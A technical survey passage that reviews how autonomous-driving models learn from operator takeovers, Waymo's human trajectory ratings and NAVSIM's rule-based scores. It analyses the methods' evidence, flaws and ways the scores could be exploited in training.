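Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to discard needless disengagements by looking for a cause in the behaviour of other road users. They train a prediction model on the traffic that the driving policy met during training. For each road user near the car, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the model gives the position the road user actually reached a probability below 0.01%, the method treats the behaviour as new to the policy. It identifies the cause as the period from the first such moment to the disengagement. If no road user behaved in a new way, the method classes the disengagement as casual and discards it.

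In one example, a pedestrian who would normally have yielded speeds up and crosses in front of the car, so the cause starts when the pedestrian speeds up. The policy then trains in a simulator where the pedestrian sometimes repeats this behaviour and sometimes reacts to the car, which keeps it from memorising the right response to a single recording.

From 2,843 disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou, the researchers rebuilt 100 cases of people rushing across the road and 100 of vehicles cutting in after overtaking. They trained a policy on fewer than 5% of these cases, and it passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cut-in tests. A policy trained on plain replays of the recordings passed 55% and 58%. When practice started at the moment of disengagement instead of at the cause, the policy hardly improved. This is fairly good evidence that the trouble usually starts before the operator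 reacts, at least in these two situations.

The evidence for the filter is weaker. The filter correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 cases meant to represent casual takeovers, but these were frames of normal driving in which nobody had taken over. An actual needless takeover may well follow something that made the operator nervous, which the filter could mistake for a cause. Zhou and colleagues also do not report how many justified takeovers the filter wrongly discards.

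For learning preferences, the bigger problem is that the method counts only abnormal behaviour by others as a cause. When a car passes a parked lorry too closely, the method would discard the takeover because the lorry has done nothing unusual, even though the operator had a good reason for it. The researchers chose this restriction deliberately, and it may be sensible for preventing crashes, but it leaves out takeovers in which the operator simply disliked how the car handled an ordinary scene.

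In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat every sustained switch to manual driving on autonomous buses as a planning failure. This assumption is easier to defend on a fixed route, where engineers can perfect the maps and perception in advance, but bus operators can also take over needlessly. The researchers keep the frames before the takeover because planning failures usually appear there and emergency manoeuvres may distort later frames.

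### Preference pairs from a simulated expert

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turns takeovers into preference pairs. Human takeovers inspired the design, but the "expert" that takes over is always a rule-based planner with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator. It runs alongside the driving model and takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the model's by more than a set amount. At each recorded moment, the expert's action is preferred and the model's most likely action is rejected. Once the two actions are the same, the pair no longer has any effect.

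In each round of training, the model first learns to imitate the expert's takeovers, mixed with the original demonstrations, which gives it some ability to handle these situations. It then learns to prefer the expert's actions by training on the pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation that needs no frozen copy of the model.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 220 simulated routes that were not used for training. The share it finished on time and without violations rose from 25.35% before this training to 40.83% after several rounds. In a separate comparison of the training steps, imitation alone gave 29.82%, pairs alone 33.18% and both together 34.88%. Using both steps rather than pairs alone added only about four routes, so the evidence for combining them is weak. The model's driving score also rose from 68.17 to 76.67 on a second simulated benchmark, which has hidden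 hazards and was not used for training.

These results show that corrections are useful as pairs, but they provide little evidence about human takeovers. Unlike a human, the planner never gets tired or distracted, and it has information about what is behind the lorry. It also takes over whenever the model's steering differs greatly from its own, even if the model's choice is safe, so some takeovers are unnecessary.

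### Moving human corrections earlier

Ren and colleagues used takeovers recorded in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 segments with about four million frames. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the problems involved navigation, such as failing to follow the route into a right turn, 33.5% involved lane changes and 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. Many operators therefore probably took over to stay on their route, but a takeover counts the same whether the car missed a turn or nearly hit someone.

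The driving model proposes 32 six-second trajectories, follows the one it rates highest, and replans ten times a second. The researchers label a frame negative if a takeover occurs within the next six seconds, because the trajectory recorded from that frame then includes driving that the operator rejected. Four seconds before a takeover, for example, the recorded trajectory consists of four seconds of the car's driving followed by two seconds of the operator's correction. A model that imitates this trajectory learns to wait four seconds before making the correction.

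A six-second window will sometimes be too short. If a car should have changed lanes ten seconds before its turn, the frames showing its first mistake fall outside the window and count as normal driving. Any poor manoeuvre that the operator let pass also counts as normal driving.

To produce better training targets, the researchers move the correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. For a shift of $\Delta$ seconds, the new trajectory is

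$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p(s + \Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

where $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now. Suppose the takeover comes in two seconds and the operator then steers left. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the new trajectory skips the first 1.5 seconds of the recording, so the car starts to steer left after half a second. Subtracting $p(\Delta)$ slides the path back to the car's current position, which at 10 m/s means moving it 15 m.

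If the operator followed a bend, shifting the trajectory back makes it turn 15 m too early, and it may cross the kerb. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted trajectories leave the drivable area. They reject a shifted trajectory if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees, but neither test checks for kerbs.

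They therefore add the model's own 32 plans and three altered copies of each, made by stretching or squeezing the plan by random amounts. Together with the five shifted trajectories and the recorded one, these make 134 candidates for each frame. The model's own plans also help with needless takeovers, where the car may already have had a good plan.

### Scoring the candidates

A second network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score for the scene. Part of its training resembles ordinary imitation: it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory. Negative frames have only a tenth of the normal weight in this part. A second loss applies to negative frames alone and lowers the recorded trajectory's score relative to the alternatives:

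$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde{s}}\right), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}\right)$$

Here $s^*$ is the score of the recorded trajectory, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores of the alternatives, and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average that leans towards the highest of them.

Suppose the recorded trajectory scores 2 and two alternatives score 1 and 3. Then $\tilde{s}$ is 2.43, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.43})$, or about 0.50. If the recorded trajectory scored 4, the loss would be 1.76, and if it scored 0, the loss would be 0.08. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the recorded score or by raising the others. The alternative that scores 3 gets 88% of the upward push because its exponential makes up that share of the sum.

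The loss is unpaired, since it encodes only that some other trajectory would probably have been better, not which one. That suits takeover logs, because nobody knows how the plans the car never carried out would have ended. But the alternatives will often include a plan close to the one that made the operator step in. The loss raises that plan's score along with the others, even though the recorded trajectory at least ends with a correction. The scorer has to learn from the rest of its training that such a plan is bad.

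Ren and colleagues tested the scorer on 15,202 held-out frames of expert driving without takeovers. Its choices had an average displacement error of 1.56 m over six seconds, compared with 1.75 m for a scorer trained without the unpaired loss and 5.00 m for random choice. Always choosing the best available candidate would have given an error of 0.33 m, but the scorer picked that candidate only 12% of the time. The unpaired loss therefore helps even in ordinary driving, but this open-loop test doesn't measure how well the scorer judges the seconds before a takeover, where the method uses it.

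In those seconds, the researchers replace the recorded trajectory with the highest-scoring candidate if it scores more than 0.1 higher. If the recorded trajectory scores 2.00, a candidate scoring 2.05 would not replace it, but one scoring 2.30 would become the new training target. Everywhere else, the recorded trajectory remains the target. They then retrain the part of the driving model that proposes and selects trajectories, and they never run the scorer in the car.

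In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced 34.39% of the targets in the six-second window. Ideally, it would replace late corrections, keep well-timed ones, and restore the car's own plan after a needless takeover. The paper doesn't compare the scorer's decisions with human judgements of which takeovers were late or needless, so we can't tell how often the rule gets this right.

### Driving in reconstructed scenes

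For the closed-loop test, the researchers rebuilt 596 difficult scenarios from held-out takeover logs. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings into a moving three-dimensional scene, so the simulator can generate what the car's cameras and laser scanners would detect from a new position. The car carries out its own plans, but the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded motion. For example, an oncoming driver won't slow down for a car halfway round a lorry, even if a real driver would, and a driver behind won't react if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. This could make some manoeuvres look more dangerous than they are and others safer.

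Automatic checks determine whether a run succeeds. The checks named in the paper test whether the model produces a valid trajectory and whether the car hits a road user, an obstacle or a kerb. They don't cover comfort, traffic law or whether an operator would have taken over again. A car could miss its turning and still pass them all, even though navigation was the most common problem in the raw logs.

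The table shows success rates for the 587 valid scenarios. The number of cases in each category follows from the percentages.

| Scenario | Cases | Before | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
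| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The full method reduced failures from 171 to 108, and direct imitation reduced them to 145. The 37-case gap is unlikely to come from the chance selection of test scenarios. However, the paper gives only one result per method, so it's unclear how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. In one scenario, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model started braking earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a stop.

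Direct imitation did worse than the original model by five cases when another vehicle cut in and by one case when the car had to pass an obstacle. This would fit the idea that direct imitation copies late corrections, but the differences are small.

Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic is the category closest to the parked lorry, and it remains the hardest. The car succeeded in 25 of 49 cases (51.02%), compared with 20 before, so it still fails almost half the time. The five extra successes could easily be luck.

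Hand-written rules for choosing the replacement targets gave an overall success rate of 75.13%, about the same as direct imitation, so the learned scorer clearly helped. Using its scores directly as a reward to train the driving model gave 77.34%. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training may lead the model towards trajectories unlike those the scorer learned to judge.

These tests measure generalisation only to new recordings. The researchers didn't test the model in a city outside the training data, report results for a separate group of drivers, or try the retrained model on the road.

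### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The number of valid scenarios differs slightly between the two sets of runs, so the full method appears twice.

| Version | Valid cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 594 | 81.48% |
| No altered copies of the model's plans | 594 | 73.23% |
| Five altered copies of each plan instead of three | 594 | 78.62% |
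| Corrections shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 594 | 75.25% |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 594 | 75.93% |
| Full method | 591 | 81.39% |
| Scorer trained without the unpaired loss | 591 | 77.16% |
| Scorer trained with preference pairs instead | 591 | 76.31% |
| Targets replaced whenever a candidate scores higher | 591 | 79.36% |

Most of the benefit of shifting came from adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds, which brought 33 more successes. Going from one shift to three had brought only four. Perhaps many corrections come two or more seconds late. But the results also depend heavily on the number of altered copies, and without any copies the method does no better than direct imitation. All these runs used the same scenarios as the main comparison. If the researchers chose three copies and five shifts because they did best in these runs, the 81.60% is slightly inflated. Tuning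 on a separate set of scenarios would have avoided this.

The unpaired loss added 25 successes, which is suggestive evidence that it helps. The evidence for limiting the replacements is weaker. Without the time window and the 0.1 margin, the method replaced 77.87% of the targets and succeeded in 12 fewer cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The preference-pair version, which the researchers modelled on TakeAD, had the lowest success rate of the four scorer variants. It treats the recorded takeover trajectory as preferred, including the seconds before the operator reacted. Pairs suit TakeAD's own data better because its planner supplies a better action for the moment when the model chose a worse one. A human operator's correction usually comes later, when the car is already elsewhere on the road.

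## Waymo's human ratings of driving in rare situations

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has raters study recordings of rare road situations and score three possible trajectories in each from 0 to 10. The scores indicate how bad a trajectory is, whereas a takeover log records only that an operator rejected some driving. Research groups use the ratings to compare driving models and, increasingly, to train them, which makes the comparisons harder to interpret.

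Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe the dataset. It has 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of events such as a cyclist losing control, furniture on the road or a flock of birds in front of the car. Waymo searched its driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model, and people then discarded the ordinary scenes. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles and the reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the public competition, gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

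A driving model receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the last four seconds and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a trajectory for the next five seconds. The dataset has 2,037 recordings for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo publishes ratings only for the validation recordings and uses the hidden test ratings to score submissions.

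### Choosing a moment and three trajectories

A rater first watches the whole recording to work out what happened and what the car should have done. The rater then picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is clearly visible and the car has started to respond, and writes down the reason for the choice.

Raters wait for the car's response because a model receives the car's past motion as input, and a history of steady driving could bias it towards carrying on. But by then, the past motion reveals part of the answer. If the car has just slowed from 10 to 8 m/s, a model can predict from the speeds alone that it should keep braking. The test is therefore a better measure of how well a model chooses a response than of whether it would have detected the hazard in time.

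A prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three of these. At least one has to be good, and the other two should show different manoeuvres that may be worse. If a lorry is parked ahead, the three might show the car swinging wide, waiting behind it and squeezing past.

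Raters can check each trajectory against what the other road users went on to do. This makes collisions easier to spot, but it also gives raters information that no driver had. Slowing down for a child at the kerb may look needless to someone who knows that the child stayed there. As in the scenes rebuilt from takeover logs, the recorded traffic doesn't react to the trajectory being judged.

### Ten points minus deductions

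Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater takes off two points for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency, such as hesitating or changing lanes for no reason. If a trajectory has several faults at once, the rater may take off more. Without such extra deductions, the rubric gives these scores:

| Faults | Score |
|---|---|
| Needless braking | 9 |
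| Needless braking and hesitation | 8 |
| A near miss | 8 |
| A near miss and a broken traffic rule | 6 |
| A near miss, a broken traffic rule and a late reaction | 4 |

Xu, Lin and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory. A trajectory with one safety fault nominally still scores 8, and the rubric lists both collisions and near misses under safety. A trajectory that clips a cyclist could therefore score the same as one that is merely overcautious.

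Raters probably deduct more for a crash than this in practice, since a trajectory that ends in a crash often involves a late reaction too, which can lead to further deductions. Many of the trajectories that raters ranked third did score below 6. Xu, Lin and colleagues don't report how often two raters would give the same trajectory the same score, so it is unclear how large a difference between ratings has to be to be meaningful.

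### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's plan will rarely match one of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo needs a rule for scoring it. The Rater Feedback Score compares the plan with each rated trajectory three and five seconds ahead. A rectangle of tolerance, which is smaller at low speed, surrounds the rated position at each of these times, and a plan inside it gets that trajectory's full rating.

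| Speed at the start | At 3 s, sideways | At 3 s, lengthwise | At 5 s, sideways | At 5 s, lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | 1.35 m | 5.4 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Outside the rectangle, the score falls off exponentially:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

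Here $s$ is the rating, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from the rated position, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. The plan's score at each moment is the highest of the values computed from the three rated trajectories. The final score is the average of the scores at the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

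Suppose a rater gave 10 points to a trajectory that starts at 6.2 m/s and swings wide round a lorry. The scaling rule gives

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{6.2 - 1.4}{11 - 1.4} = 0.75$$

so the tolerances are 75% of their full size. A model plans the same manoeuvre but sets off more slowly, and after three seconds it is 4.5 m behind the rated position. The lengthwise tolerance is 3 m, so $d$ is 1.5 and the plan keeps $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or 3.16 points. By five seconds it has caught up to within 5.4 m and gets the full 10. If neither of the other rated trajectories gives it more, the average is 6.58.

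The score drops so steeply that a plan that misses a trajectory rated 10 by 1.4 times the tolerance at both moments already gets the minimum score of 4.

Because of the floor, a score of 4 can mean either that raters disliked this kind of driving or that nobody rated it. A plan that matches a trajectory rated 1, perhaps because it drives into the lorry, scores 4. A sensible plan to pull in behind the lorry and let the oncoming traffic clear also scores 4 if none of the three rated trajectories did anything similar. In one of Waymo's examples, the model scores 4 because it turns right while all three rated trajectories turn left.

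A dangerous plan can also fall within the tolerances. Waymo made the lengthwise tolerance four times as large as in its earlier motion-prediction contests because cameras measure distance poorly. Suppose a car travelling at 11 m/s has to stop for a pedestrian, and the 10-point trajectory stops 3 m short of the pedestrian. A plan that stops 4 m further on would hit the pedestrian but still be within tolerance at both moments.

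Whether that plan gets 10 points may depend on which official description of the score is right. If a rater had also scored a trajectory that hits the pedestrian, the paper's rule would still give the plan the highest available value, 10. Under the rule on Waymo's web page, a plan gets the rating of the closest rated trajectory, so this plan would get the low rating of the one that hits the pedestrian. *NTR* (2026), which presents a competing driving model, also describes closest matching in its appendix. The web page also describes the floor as applying to plans outside the tolerances. If the floor applied separately at each moment, the slow plan round the lorry would score 7 instead of 6.58.

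### How Waymo checked the score

Xu, Lin and colleagues tested the score on four versions of a simplified Waymo driving model. The original scored 7.14, and each later version added one more feature that should help in rare situations. Training on the rare recordings raised the score to 7.22, using several cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several plans before choosing one raised it to 7.39.

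The four versions rank in the expected order, but this is fairly weak evidence. Each step in the ranking is less than a tenth of a point, the paper gives no margins of error, and a plain distance measure might have ranked the versions the same way. A more direct check would have been to show raters the models' own plans and compare their ratings with the calculated scores.

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a better test, in which a simulated car followed the rated trajectories while the other traffic reacted to it. The test measured collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar outcomes. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for displacement error. This is good evidence that raters prefer plans that work well when a car carries them out. It is weaker evidence for the score's formula, because each rated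 trajectory lies at the centre of its own tolerance rectangle. The test doesn't show how well the formula scores plans that fall between the rated ones, as most models' plans do.

Across 19 entries to the competition, models with lower displacement error tended to have better Rater Feedback Scores, but the relation was weak. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most entries, and HMVLM had the opposite pattern. Xu, Lin and colleagues conclude that displacement error isn't enough to judge driving in rare situations. They are probably right, but a weak relation between two measures doesn't show which is closer to human judgement. The simulation result is more useful for that.

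The car's actual driving in the validation recordings scored 8.13 on average, which is another useful reference point. The recordings include both automated and manual driving, although some papers call this score the human level. Part of the gap to 10 may come from good driving that scored lower because it resembled none of the three rated trajectories.

### Training on the ratings

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the vision-language model that won Waymo's 2025 competition. The model writes its trajectory as text. It first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo driving in rare situations. The researchers then trained it on the 479 rated validation scenes, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward.

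Group relative policy optimisation has the model propose several plans for the same scene and compares each plan's reward with the group's average. If four plans score 10, 8, 4 and 4, the average is 6.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Poutine used this method with eight plans per scene. If all eight are nearly alike, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the scene.

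*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called DIAL. It proposes two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down, so the group of plans nearly always contains some contrast.

In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model name a manoeuvre before it plans a trajectory. Their full reward combines the Rater Feedback Score with points for naming the right manoeuvre and for carrying out the one it named. They also tested the Rater Feedback Score on its own.

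In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) train a small controller on 120 rated scenes to set how strongly a driving model's written reasoning affects its trajectory. They use an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes its reasoning before it plans, and leave it unchanged.

| System | Scenes used for the test | Before training on ratings | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Waymo's hidden test set | 7.91 | 7.99 |
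| DriveMA, with the score as the only reward | Waymo's hidden test set | 7.893 | 8.009 |
| DIAL | 100 held-out validation scenes | 7.696 | 8.211 |
| Seo and Joa's controller | 358 held-out validation scenes | 8.236 | 8.303 |

All four scores went up on scenes not used for training, with gains of about a tenth of a point on the hidden test set. A few hundred rated scenes are evidently enough to improve a model's score, which is encouraging because ratings are expensive.

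DIAL's larger gain should be discounted somewhat because Lu and colleagues used the 100 held-out scenes to choose which saved version of the model to report. Its score of 8.211 is therefore the highest among the versions they tested on those scenes. Seo and Joa likewise report the best of four versions on their held-out scenes.

Xu, Lin and colleagues argue that this kind of training works best when the reward is the score itself. They point out that Poutine gained more than AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward was displacement error. The two models also differ in their training data and in the written explanations they learned from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

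Waymo's "Spotlight" category contains difficult scenes that its staff picked by hand. Training DriveMA on the Rater Feedback Score alone raised its overall score by 0.116, but its Spotlight score fell from 7.189 to 7.146. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of improvement on the Spotlight scenes, where it would matter most.

### When the test is also the training target

Lu and colleagues name two ways a model trained to raise this score could exploit how it works rather than drive more as raters prefer. The score checks a plan only at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve in between without lowering the score. The score also takes the best match among the three rated trajectories, so a model can specialise in whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match.

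In a version of DIAL that proposed all its plans for a single predicted manoeuvre, the score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while the held-out score fell from its peak of 7.864. Curious-VLA, another model trained on the ratings, gained 1.33 points over all 438 rated scenes but only 0.15 on the 100 held-out ones, so it had mostly learned the answers for the scenes it trained on.

To make the reward harder to exploit, Lu and colleagues checked plans at every second from one to five and blended the three rated trajectories instead of taking the best match. Blending raised the best held-out score from 7.990 to 8.147. The extra checks without blending left it about the same, at 7.965. They may still have helped, because the held-out score was based only on the plan at three and five seconds and would have missed a swerve in between.

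Holding out scenes exposes memorised answers, but it can't expose a habit that exploits the scoring rule, because the same rule applies to the new scenes. The floor of 4 creates an incentive for one such habit. Suppose a model can choose between two plans:

- A bold plan has a 70% chance of matching a 10-point trajectory and a 30% chance of matching one rated 0 because it ends in a crash.
- A careful plan is certain to match an 8-point trajectory.

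The floor raises the bold plan's average score from 7 to $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$, which is enough for training to favour it over the careful plan. The floor was probably harmless when the score only ranked finished models, but when the score is used as a reward, the floor makes the worst outcomes look less bad than the raters judged them to be.

None of this shows that Poutine or DriveMA drives recklessly. Both started from models that imitate ordinary driving, and the training penalises large departures from the starting model. DriveMA's displacement error also fell from 2.77 to 2.63 m when the model was trained on the score alone, which suggests that its plans moved closer to good driving in general. But a rise in the score from 7.9 to 8.0 is weaker evidence of better driving for a model trained on that score than for one that never used it.

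A high score can also come from the way plans are selected. When Lu and colleagues sampled 128 plans for each scene and used the ratings to pick the best, the chosen plans averaged 9.14, far above the 8.13 of the recorded driving. They did this before any training on ratings, to measure the range of plans the model could produce. Ratings aren't available to a car on the road, so 9.14 doesn't measure how well the model drives.

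The most convincing check would be to have new raters judge a model's plans from before and after training, without knowing which are which. Even a few hundred scenes would help show whether the model drives better or has only learned to score better on the formula.

### Preference pairs from a vision-language model

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tried to replace most of the raters' work with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate driving model, trained on Waymo's internal data, proposes 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini gets camera images from the last few seconds, an overhead drawing of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. It works through a fixed list of questions about the scene, the other road users and the risks, then picks one trajectory. The pick forms a preference pair with each of the other 11, and the driving model trains on these pairs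 with direct preference optimisation.

The researchers checked Gemini's picks against the human ratings before any training. The table compares those picks with simpler ways of choosing among the 12 trajectories.

| Choice among the 12 trajectories | Average Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini's pick | 7.297 |
| The most central trajectory | 7.292 |
| The one the driving model considers most likely | 7.228 |
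| Average of all 12 | 7.083 |

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues compare Gemini's picks with the most likely trajectory and call Gemini a high-quality proxy for human preference. But Gemini's picks score only 0.07 points higher, and choosing the most central trajectory does almost exactly as well. The picks did reduce displacement error by 7.8%. The researchers attribute the small gain in score to the metric's tolerances, because once a plan is inside the rectangle, moving closer to a rated trajectory doesn't raise its score. That is plausible, but the ratings still provide little support for calling Gemini a high-quality proxy. A direct test would have been to ask Gemini to choose among the three trajectories that people had rated and count how often it chose their favourite.

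The results after training are more impressive.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.293 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.443 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the top-rated trajectory | 7.845 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then pairs from human ratings | 8.014 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.164 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's pairs helped most after the model had learned to imitate the trajectories that people rated highest. That imitation accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain, so the best version still depends heavily on human judgement. On their own, Gemini's pairs raised the score slightly but made the displacement error much worse. The small rise is unlikely to come from exploiting the scoring formula, because Gemini chose from pictures without using it.

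Gemini's pairs led to a Rater Feedback Score 0.15 points higher than the human pairs did, but a worse displacement error. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini gives a richer signal because it supplies 11 pairs per scene, while the three human-rated trajectories yield only three. If so, the advantage may come from the number of pairs rather than Gemini's judgement. Limiting Gemini to three pairs per scene would have tested this. Gemini also compared trajectories that the driving model had proposed, so its pairs may have been more relevant to that model's mistakes.

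The researchers used Waymo's internal maps and tracking data, and they say that their scores can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

### Current scores and unfamiliar cities

Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. The highest test score in a published paper is 8.135, which Seo and Joa reported in October. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 in November. DriveMA scored 8.079 and Poutine scored 7.986.

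All four of these systems learned from the Rater Feedback Score in some way. *GGDriver*'s developers describe it as pure imitation learning without a reward model, but the network that ranks its 64 candidate plans learned to predict each plan's Rater Feedback Score. Seo and Joa don't give a test score for Alpamayo 1.5 without their controller. On the held-out validation scenes the controller added only 0.07 points, so most of the 8.135 probably comes from the original model.

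The top scores are too close to rank the systems with confidence. If scores vary from scene to scene by about 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the top two systems. Comparing systems scene by scene would be more precise but would require scores for each scene. Waymo also lets each team submit six entries every 30 days, so a team can gradually tune its system to the test set. Zheng and colleagues report test scores for eight versions of their smaller model, and the one they present as their method is the best of the eight.

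*GGDriver* scored higher than Poutine in construction zones (8.77, up from 8.36) but barely higher around cyclists (7.85, up from 7.83). Spotlight scenes remain much harder than average, and DriveMA's larger model scored 7.17 on them.

The test set also includes cities that appear in neither the training nor the validation recordings, so it tests models in new places, which many of the off-road studies do not do. Most of the data comes from three cities, which Waymo identifies only by letters. The published scores are averages over 11 types of scenario, not over cities. If a tenth of the test scenes came from new cities and a model scored one point lower there, its overall score would fall by only 0.1. Publishing a separate average for the new cities would reveal such a drop without disclosing any ratings.

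Scores tend to be lower on the test set than on the validation set. Before it had trained on any ratings, Poutine scored 8.12 on validation and 7.91 on test, and Seo and Joa's system scored 8.303 and 8.135. New cities may be part of the reason, but the test scenes may also be harder, and both teams had used validation scores to choose between versions of their systems.

Rowe and colleagues tested transfer to a new place more clearly. They trained a version of Poutine only on Japanese recordings, in which cars drive on the left, and it scored 7.74 on Waymo's American validation scenes. The same vision-language model scored 5.59 without any driving training. This is strong evidence that driving skill learned by imitation carries over to another country. It shows little about preferences, because this version was not trained on ratings, and nobody has run a comparable test of the American raters'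 judgements on Japanese roads.

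## When human choices and automatic safety scores disagree

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score needs people to study every test scene. NAVSIM, the benchmark built on real recordings, instead uses a program that scores driving by rules about collisions, road boundaries, progress and comfort, so developers can score any number of trajectories and train on the results. But the rules penalise some driving that most people would approve of, and people sometimes approve of driving because they have overlooked a hazard.

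### Vetoes and weights

*NAVSIM* (2024) sets out the original score for a four-second trajectory:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

If either of the first two factors is 0, the whole score is 0. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other three terms are combined in a weighted average. EP measures progress as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car is ever too close in time to a collision, assuming constant speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C measures comfort, based on limits on acceleration and jerk.

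A car that passes the parked lorry with 90% of the possible progress and no faults scores 0.96. If its time to collision falls below the limit on the way, the score drops to 0.54, slightly less than the 0.58 it would get for staying stopped behind the lorry. If it clips the lorry, it scores 0.

Recorded human driving scores 94.8 out of 100 on the test scenes and loses points almost entirely on progress. This is partly because the developers removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80, and a single veto or time-to-collision fault puts a score below that. The benchmark therefore leaves out scenes in which a driver sensibly left the drivable area, such as to let an ambulance through, and can't be used to measure how often the drivable-area veto is wrong.

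Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version with more rules.

| Component | Role |
|---|---|
| Collision that the car causes | Veto |
| Leaving the drivable area | Veto |
| Driving in an oncoming lane | Veto |
| Running a red light | Veto |
| Progress | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping | Weight 2 |
| Comfort, given the car's recent motion | Weight 2 |
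| Consistency between successive plans | Weight 2 |

*CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model tested on the benchmark, lists the default limits. The lane-keeping score drops to 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its route for 2 seconds outside a junction. The oncoming-lane veto applies in full if the car travels 6 m in an oncoming lane within one second, so a car that swings wide round the lorry at 22 km/h could score 0.

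Cao and colleagues added a filter to prevent this. If the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, the violation doesn't lower the score. The filter removes the penalty for a sensible pass round the lorry, but also for a plan that drifts into the oncoming lane for no reason in that scene. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe. The developers later corrected the filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction separately.

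Across 83 planners, the new score correlated at 0.89 with results from full closed-loop simulation. But the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans because the simulator doesn't support them, so it provides no evidence that the score treats lane keeping sensibly.

### Pairs that the score handles badly

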